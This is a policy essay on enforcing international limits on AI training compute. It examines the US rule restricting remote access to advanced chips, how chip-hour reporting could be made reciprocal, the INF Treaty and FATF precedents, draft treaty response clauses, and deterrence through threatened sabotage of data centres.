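A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for companies from restricted countries. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists the restricted countries as Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

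The rule can cover customers whose offices are outside China. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. An independent Singaporean company can also trigger the rule if it uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or if it provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that providers may therefore have to learn about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not allow.

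Splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the threshold either, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether a provider must also add up the capacity rented by separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each is far below the threshold, but together they exceed it by about 30%.

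The supplier is expected to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and it can't protect itself by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

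The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. The operator then needs a licence even if it played no part in the original export, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Data centres that already provide such customers with a "significant volume" of compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by that date is not enough. The transition clause does not define "significant volume", but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million units would count.

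The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as on online shops and social networks. To rely on this exemption, a provider would have to know that its customer wasn't also training a chatbot on the same chips, and ordinary billing records can't show that.

A separate provision requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the recipient's customers are. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the control on rentals has no such exemption. Microsoft could therefore send chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company.

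The rental control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. In 2024 the US government drafted rules requiring American cloud providers to check their customers. *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) lists these checks among several new restrictions on technology links with China.

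### What 12 million units amount to

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring twice as high just because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The trigger is therefore:

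12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, these chips perform:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than twice the strictest limit in the treaty proposals but a quarter of the next strictest, 10^25 FLOP. The same chips would need just over a year to reach that higher limit. They would draw about 0.76 megawatts, far too little to detect by satellite, so a provider's records can reveal users that outside observation would miss.

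It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with a Blackwell chip that has a score of about 36,000.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the limit in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have let a single recipient import chips totalling 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is loose because the old limit applied to a year's shipments, while the new one applies to how much capacity restricted customers can use.

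A limit on capacity is also an imperfect limit on training. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and perform 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP without triggering the rule. Renting 1,000 for a day would apparently trigger it, although they would perform only 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute agreement could avoid this problem by counting chip-hours instead of capacity.

### Whom Washington can punish

American law reaches the parties to a rental very unevenly:

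| Party | What Washington can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| American chip supplier or cloud company | Fine it, or prosecute it for deliberate breaches | Investigators need evidence of what it knew |
| Foreign provider with American chips | Cut off future supplies; fine it if it has assets within reach | The chips it already has keep working |
| Foreign provider with only Chinese chips | Very little under this rule | It has no American supply to lose |
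| Chinese customer | Restrict what others may sell to it | Beijing will not help enforce the rule |
| Host government | Restrict imports from the country or tighten its export status | The penalty also hurts American trade and diplomacy |

BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may add foreign companies involved in evasion to its Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

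A foreign provider may obey even if no American court can reach it, because it will need new chips in a few years. Suppose Chinese customers bring in a share s of its business and it can't replace them. If it complies, it keeps 1 − s. If it ignores the rule, there is a chance q that Washington finds out and cuts off its supply, which eventually ends the business, so it can expect to keep 1 − q. Complying pays when:

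q > s

A provider that earns 10% of its income from Chinese customers should comply if the chance of losing its chip supply is above 10%. If it earns 80% from them, that chance would have to be above 80%, and the provider might prefer to earn as much as it can from the chips it already has. The rule is therefore weakest against the providers that depend most on Chinese customers for income.

When demand is high, a provider loses less money by refusing a customer to comply with the rules, because it can rent the same chips to someone else. Serene Nah of Digital Realty, which is choosing tenants for a new 50-megawatt site in Singapore, told The Business Times that so many companies had approached it that "we have to pick". Lenders may also push providers to comply. Katten advises lenders to check a data centre's exposure to export controls before financing it, and banks have similar reasons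 to avoid customers from countries on international watchlists.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Law firms and a member of Congress have given reasons to doubt that existing law covers rented computing power. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale quotes this guidance and adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it regulate such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, had told Congress that existing physical controls did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

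BIS now says that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. When BIS announced that rule, it also asked for public comments on the risks of rented infrastructure, which suggests that it had not yet decided how to address them.

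The government's best argument is that it is regulating American hardware, not the rental. Export law has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and a data centre that takes on a forbidden customer changes how its chips are used. This argument is more convincing for chips shipped after 19 November than for rentals agreed in 2024, because suppliers must now tell recipients about the restriction in writing. A compute agreement would be safer if it relied on a statute rather than an agency's changing interpretation, because a rival could not be sure the next administration would read the law the same way.

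There is also some doubt about how firmly the Commerce Department will apply the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, but BIS will have to process the applications and investigate breaches. On the day the rule came out, President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over restrictions on the cloud company Megaspeed.

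### The first two weeks

Southeast Asian governments cooperated without endorsing the rule. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other states' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said Singapore already tracks how its data centres use advanced chips. Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips are used, since Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but only 1% of the chips are used there.

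Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. Malaysia will also require them to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could compare those figures with the chip-hours that a provider reports, and a large gap might mean the provider had left out a customer.

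Providers' reactions depended on who their customers were. Keppel, a Singaporean operator, expected no significant effect on its data centres. Operators with Chinese customers were the most exposed. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies predicted that new projects with Chinese links would be delayed by months. Investors also expected the rule to matter. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in the chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

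China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). These are only statements, and the first real evidence of compliance will come after the February deadline, by which providers must obtain licences or give up their large Chinese customers.

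### Checking customers and selling to them

A provider that investigates its customers thoroughly may lose them to one that doesn't. The checks cost money, and the more suspicious a large customer looks, the more income the provider loses by turning it away. Some providers may also break the rules themselves. American officials visited the cloud provider Megaspeed in June 2025 to verify its chips, but the United States did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026.

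In early November, Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This limit resembles an older American control on data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. But a site with 10,000 H100s could follow Nvidia's limit and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the new trigger.

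The presumption of knowledge gives providers less reason to ignore what their customers do, since a provider that can't describe its customers may be unable to buy chips. Contracts can also help. Katten recommends that providers ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. These clauses help only if the provider uses them, so an agreement might require auditors whom the provider does not choose.

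### Customers who use several providers

A customer can stay below the threshold by renting from several companies. Five providers could each rent it 750 H100s without needing a licence for that customer. Together, the 3,750 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, even if slower connections between the sites cut utilisation from 40% to 35%. The rule's definition of linked data centres might cover this arrangement if the sites worked as a unit, but each provider would see only its own part.

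Someone therefore has to add up each customer's computing use across accounts. Providers could send each large customer's identity and chip-hours to a national agency, which would look for the same owner behind different names. If providers didn't want to reveal names, they could send codes calculated from company registration numbers. Simple hashes of those numbers would not hide the customers' identities, because anyone could hash every number in a public company register and look for matches. The providers would need to use a secret key when calculating the codes, or compare their lists inside a secure facility.

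Confidentiality matters here because several cloud companies also develop AI models. A start-up that explains its training plans to Google or Amazon may be informing a competitor. The customer's identity, chip type and chip-hours are enough for a first check and reveal much less than training plans would. The provider could leave questions about the work itself to an independent auditor, who would use the sampled reruns described earlier.

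### Reporting in both directions

The American rule gives the US government information about Chinese users but gives the Chinese government none about American users. A compute agreement could make this reporting reciprocal. Each country would require its own providers, including their foreign branches, to report every customer who uses more than an agreed number of chip-hours, whatever the customer's nationality.

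Breaking a limit of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.6 million H100-hours at a cautious 60% utilisation. Providers could report any customer that uses a tenth of this within 90 days, to catch customers that spread the work among as many as ten providers. That threshold is 460,000 chip-hours, or about 210 H100s running continuously. National agencies would combine the reports and exchange totals without names. They would identify a customer to the other side only if its total were large enough for a forbidden run.

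If a developer rented half its chips from an American provider and half from a Chinese one, neither agency would see the total, so the agencies would also have to match customers across borders. Chinese companies could not send their records straight to Washington, because China's Data Security Law bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Providers in third countries would also need to join, or customers would move to them.

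A Chinese provider that honestly reported all its chip-hours might also reveal chips it had obtained in violation of US export controls. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power, and Tom's Hardware reports that some of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the reports to enforce its export controls, and that promise would be hard to defend in Congress.

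State ownership creates a deeper problem, because the government that runs the reporting system may also control the provider and the customer. China Telecom is unlikely to report a secret military project against Beijing's wishes. American providers are private, but Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all hold Pentagon cloud contracts, and secrecy laws would prevent them from describing that work to China. The parties could let each government declare its classified use as a single block of chip-hours, without saying what it was for. The block would have to stay below 4.6 million chip-hours every 90 days to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. That is about 2,100 H100s running continuously, and neither country's military is likely to accept so low a limit.

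## What happens after a suspected breach

A government may learn from monitoring that a rival has probably broken a compute cap, but it still has to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, raised this problem in his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". He thought negotiators worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would follow. A state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction has little reason to fear discovery, he wrote (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

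Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four possible consequences for the violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. Economic sanctions might deter a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might avoid imposing them to protect its other plans.

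### Restoring the balance or going further

Iklé doubted that restoring the old balance would be enough to deter cheating, because a violator would gain an advantage if it escaped detection and would be no worse off than before the agreement if it was caught.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Let G be what the cheat gains if nobody responds, q the chance that the victim detects the breach, r the chance that the victim then responds, and P the penalty beyond restoring the balance. Assume that any response comes early enough to cancel the gain. Cheating does not pay when:

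q × r × P > (1 − q × r) × G

Without a penalty, cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. Suppose the gain from cheating, G, is 10 points and the chance of detection is 80%. If the victim always responds, a penalty above 2.5 points is enough to deter cheating. If it responds only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 15 points. Good monitoring can therefore fail to deter a cheater who doubts that the victim will respond.

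In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of ending the agreement deterred cheating because each state did better under mutual restraint than in an open race. Iklé's objection applies to a state that values restraint little. He argued that to deter such a state, the victim must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race.

Other countries may not help. Roberts points out that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's violations. Allies had also come to doubt American evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that the plant had made weapons. But Roberts adds that some governments find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it.

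### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a state can detect a violation and still fail to reverse it. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspections ended in 2001.

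Russia probably began secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains how Russia used tests to disguise it. The treaty let Russia test a missile to ranges beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 this way, then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. A developer could similarly disguise a large training run by splitting it into smaller runs that each appear to be within the limit.

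American officials reportedly noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it and, the same month, accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its Mk-41 missile launchers, according to NTI (2019). The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which existed to settle such disputes, met in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress, and Russia reportedly began deploying the missile between the two meetings.

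In December 2017 the United States started research, which the treaty allowed, on a similar missile and announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the Russian one. It promised to end both if Russia complied. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the limit, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended six months later. The White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed.

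US withdrawal from the INF Treaty was a weak punishment because it also freed Russia from the treaty's ban. Jim Mattis, the US defense secretary, had told senators in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, so the United States had limited reason to give up much to reverse it. NATO also said it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had eventually dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, but its leader wanted new arms agreements that the United States was withholding. The United States had nothing comparable to offer Russia in 2019.

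### Six responses, from a question to withdrawal

Between ignoring a suspected breach and leaving the agreement, a government has several options. Dunworth describes how weapons treaties arrange responses as a ladder, so that a dispute does not escalate at once. For a compute agreement, the ladder might have six steps:

| Response | Who must act | How fast | Cost to those who act |
|---|---|---|---|
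| Private query | The suspicious government | Hours or days | May reveal its intelligence sources and gives a cheat time to hide evidence |
| Consultation | Both governments, usually through a commission | Days with strict deadlines, years without | A forbidden run may continue during the talks |
| Closer inspection | The suspected government must open the site | A day to several weeks | The accuser may have to accept similar inspections |
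| Proportionate suspension | The injured government | Days | It loses some benefits of the agreement and risks retaliation |
| Exclusion from trade | Suppliers, customers and their governments | Days to stop shipments, often months or years to have an effect | Lost business and possible countermeasures |
| Withdrawal | The injured government | Usually after several months' notice | It loses the remaining limits and monitoring |

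Someone has to start each step, and Dunworth notes that a gradual approach depends on institutions and political support to keep it moving. The parties could reduce delays by agreeing in advance on what follows each step. For example, an unanswered query could lead automatically to an inspection request, and if one side refused the inspection, the other could be entitled to suspend part of the agreement.

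Suspension has a basis in general international law, which lets a state take countermeasures against another that has broken an obligation to it. In a dispute over an air services agreement, the United States stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal upheld its right to do so. Dunworth warns that it is less clear whether states may use countermeasures under arms control treaties. A ban on using chemical weapons, for example, protects people as well as governments, so one violation may not justify another. This objection would probably be weaker for a cap on training runs. A suspension would still be hard to defend politically without credible evidence from a source other than the accuser.

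Courts are unlikely to provide that evidence. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take disputes there by mutual consent, but none has done so.

### A suspicious cluster

Suppose states A and B have agreed to forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP and to declare every data centre with more than 1,000 H100s. Satellite images show A an undeclared building in B that appears to use about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. If those chips are all training one model at 40% utilisation, the run will pass the limit on its 29th day.

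A doesn't know whether the building contains AI chips at all. Suppose that one in five suspicions of this kind turns out to be right. A cheat fails to give a convincing explanation 70% of the time, and an honest government fails 20% of the time. If A then asks to inspect, a cheat refuses 80% of the time. An honest government refuses 20% of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. These illustrative figures give:

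| What A has learned | Chance of a forbidden run |
|---|---|
| B has an undeclared building with high power use | 20% |
| B's explanation is unconvincing | 47% |
| B also refuses an inspection | 78% |

If A withdrew as soon as it found the building, it would be wrong four times out of five. Even if it waited until B refused an inspection, it would be wrong more than one time in five. A limited, reversible suspension is therefore safer than withdrawal at this stage.

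But A has little time to escalate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require an accused state to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If A sends its query on the tenth day of the run, B must explain by the 15th. Suppose the agreement's council takes five more days to approve an inspection and B has another day to open the site. Inspectors then arrive on the 21st day, when the run has used about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If A's analysts had spent nine more days checking their evidence, inspectors would have arrived just after the run passed the limit.

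These deadlines would be too slow for the training limit in the same draft. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, but 10,000 H100s can reach that in less than three days, before B would have to explain itself.

A could ask B to shut down the building during the inquiry and promise to cover the cost if the suspicion proved false. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 H100s for two weeks costs about $6.7 million. A could check the shutdown with thermal images, which would show whether the building had cooled. A cheating government would lose time on its training run, while an honest one would have little to lose unless the site did urgent military work, in which case it might still refuse.

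If inspectors find that the building belongs to a bitcoin miner, B explains the mistake, A pays for the shutdown and lifts any measures it has taken, and both governments study what misled the analysts. If inspectors find an AI company's chips that were used only to answer customers' questions, B has still broken its duty to declare the building. B could fix this by registering the site and penalising the company, without any dispute over a training run.

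If inspectors find a forbidden run before it passes the limit, B can stop it and move the chips to a monitored site. A finished run is harder to remedy, because B cannot prove that it has deleted the model. A could restore the balance by training an equally capable model, but then two states would have a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Removing B's chips would make it harder for B to train a successor or run many copies of the model, but would not delete the model.

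B might also claim that missing chips were stolen. Suppose purchase records list 10,000 H100s but inspectors count only 7,000. At 40% utilisation, the other 3,000 could break the limit in about 97 days. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest that chips could require a regularly renewed digital licence to operate. If the licensing system were secure, the parties could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, so it would matter less whether B was telling the truth.

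### Listing countries instead of inspecting banks

If B keeps refusing to cooperate, other states can make doing business with B more expensive. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has used this kind of pressure for decades. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty, and it cannot inspect or fine banks.

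The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews whether each country has suitable laws and whether its regulators enforce them. It can put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they fix them, and it puts the most serious cases on a "blacklist". The FATF asks governments to make their banks examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that handles such a transaction badly risks large fines and the loss of the partner banks it needs to process dollar payments. Many banks therefore avoid these countries, although nobody has ordered them to stop all business there.

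Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, considers the FATF especially effective at changing how states behave. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards (Trager 2026). But many countries might have joined or passed new laws for other reasons, so we can't tell from these numbers alone how much its lists matter.

Comparisons between listed countries and others provide more direct evidence. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to bring their terrorist financing laws into line with FATF standards. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6%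 of its GDP on average. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki studied international bank messages in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

These studies all have difficulty isolating the effect of listing, because the FATF lists countries whose financial systems have problems, and those problems might drive away investors even without a list. Still, the findings together make it likely that listing itself does economic harm.

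The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were much less effective at using them. Pressure from the FATF can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, because banks may drop charities and small money-transfer companies rather than investigate each one. And it has limited effect on governments that accept isolation, such as North Korea, which has been on the blacklist for many years and still pursues nuclear weapons.

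Powerful countries are better protected from being listed. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but resisted Ukrainian requests to blacklist it. Members decide by consensus, so a few friendly governments can block a listing. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with a law requiring companies to report their owners, but the US Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

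### An AI body on the same model

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, Trager proposed a similar organisation for AI. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. A standards body would require less of them, and he thinks governments could set one up within months through a summit or ministerial declaration.

Member governments would write safety standards and turn them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process. The organisation would certify countries that met the standards and identify those that didn't. Members could then refuse to buy AI products from the countries that fell short, or to sell them chips, cloud services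 and advanced models. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea memory, Germany advanced optical equipment, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips.

Trager argues that the body could check much of this without inspectors. For example, it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But the FATF's record suggests that countries can have good laws and enforce them poorly. Trager therefore proposes that the body also collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and that leading developers share information directly. How useful that data would be depends on whether the body could check it.

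The FATF's process suits lasting regulatory failures better than a single forbidden training run. The FATF normally gives a country a year to improve after a poor review before considering whether to list it. A developer could finish several 90-day runs in that time. An AI body could act faster, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But adopting a new standard is usually easier than agreeing that a particular country has broken one.

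### Whether it could discipline the United States or China

Excluding a country works best when it needs something that others can withhold. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Countries other than the United States and China therefore have only about 10% between them, so their refusal to rent computing power to American developers would do little damage.

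Countries that supply the United States could do more damage by withholding chipmaking machines, memory and chip manufacturing, but this would work slowly, and their companies would lose American customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets its strength partly from banks' fear of losing access to dollars, a threat that would not work against the United States.

Customers may be a better source of pressure than suppliers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. An American developer that wanted those customers would have a commercial reason to comply, even if the US government objected. This could work for commercial models, but a government that wanted a secret military model would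 have no foreign sales to lose.

China is easier to exclude because it needs more foreign computing power. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology businesses get a fifth of their AI computing power through remote access. But China can retaliate by withholding rare earths. That threat led President Trump to lower tariffs last year, according to the Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*.

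The United States could also threaten exclusion before an agreement exists. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. As with refusal by chip suppliers, the threat would work only if China expected trade to stay open once it complied.

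Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join his proposed body, especially if their trading partners did. They might, if the standards required little more than they were already prepared to do. If the standards were stricter, smaller members would have to decide whether they were willing to lose business by declaring that either country had failed to meet them.

### The response clauses in a draft treaty

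Scher and colleagues have written a much stricter system into their draft. A technical body would monitor compliance, and an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The main response clauses work as follows:

| Stage | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Query | The accused state must respond within 36 hours and explain within five days |
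| Special inspection | If the council agrees by consensus, the state must open the site within 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation | The council can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions |
| Emergency action | A state may use proportionate measures, including force, to stop the development of superintelligence |
| Withdrawal | A state must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

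The 24-hour deadline leaves little time to move thousands of chips, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. It could reject individual inspectors, which would help protect secrets but might cause delay.

The consensus requirement is a more serious weakness. Unless the suspected state has to abstain, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Removing the suspected state's vote would solve this, but on a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone. A panel of technical experts from other countries could vote instead, although both powers might distrust it.

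The draft provides another safeguard by letting the United States and China each keep their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned. If the council deadlocked, either government could judge the evidence for itself. That would help it decide whether to suspend its own restraint, but would not get inspectors into the building.

The most controversial clause, which Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions", covers emergency action. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone, so states may need to act before it exists. Outside emergencies, a state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If it used force, it would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The council would review the action, and the other parties would promise not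 to retaliate against a justified one.

Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat openly would deter violations and that written conditions would limit abuse. They cite sanctions and military strikes against Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would accept an attack on its territory because it had signed a promise not to retaliate.

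The same problem affects withdrawal. A government that leaves because it wants to build a forbidden model is unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. This could make withdrawal less dangerous, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

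### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project before it succeeded. A state that foresaw this would not make the attempt. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already roughly describes relations between the major powers.

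Ordinary retaliation may come too late if the cheat has already gained a lasting lead. A threat to disable the cheat's data centres would address this weakness, and it doesn't require inspectors, a council or an agreed compute threshold. Large data centres are expensive, hard to move and dependent on outside power, so a state could not be confident of protecting them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can make the situation more stable by explaining how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

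The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on how easily rivals can detect a threat. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a bid for AI dominance could look like ordinary commercial development. The decisive advance might come from a new algorithm rather than a larger data centre. Rivals might notice too late, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In the example of the suspicious cluster, a government that attacked as soon as it had any evidence would hit the wrong target four times out of five.

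The states would also need a similar idea of what would provoke an attack. If China saw an American project as an attempt at dominance but Washington saw it as a routine product upgrade, the threat of attack would not deter Washington, because it would not know the threat applied. Publishing a clear limit would help, but would raise the same problems of measurement and outdated thresholds as a treaty.

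The other main objection is the risk of escalation. A state that lost an important data centre might respond with sabotage or military force, and two nuclear powers could find it hard to stop the conflict from growing. A state that expected its rival to avoid that risk might doubt the threat of attack and keep breaking the rules. Supporters can reply that deterrence needs only a reasonable fear of attack, and that states have often absorbed covert sabotage without going to war. But those cases are a limited guide if each government believes that losing the AI race would threaten its survival.

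Fear of sabotage would also change how states house their chips. They could spread the chips among smaller sites, put them underground or keep their locations secret. Each would protect against attack but make it harder for a rival to confirm that no forbidden run was taking place. Limited inspections could reduce the rival's uncertainty, but a government that feared sabotage would hesitate to show inspectors where its chips were.
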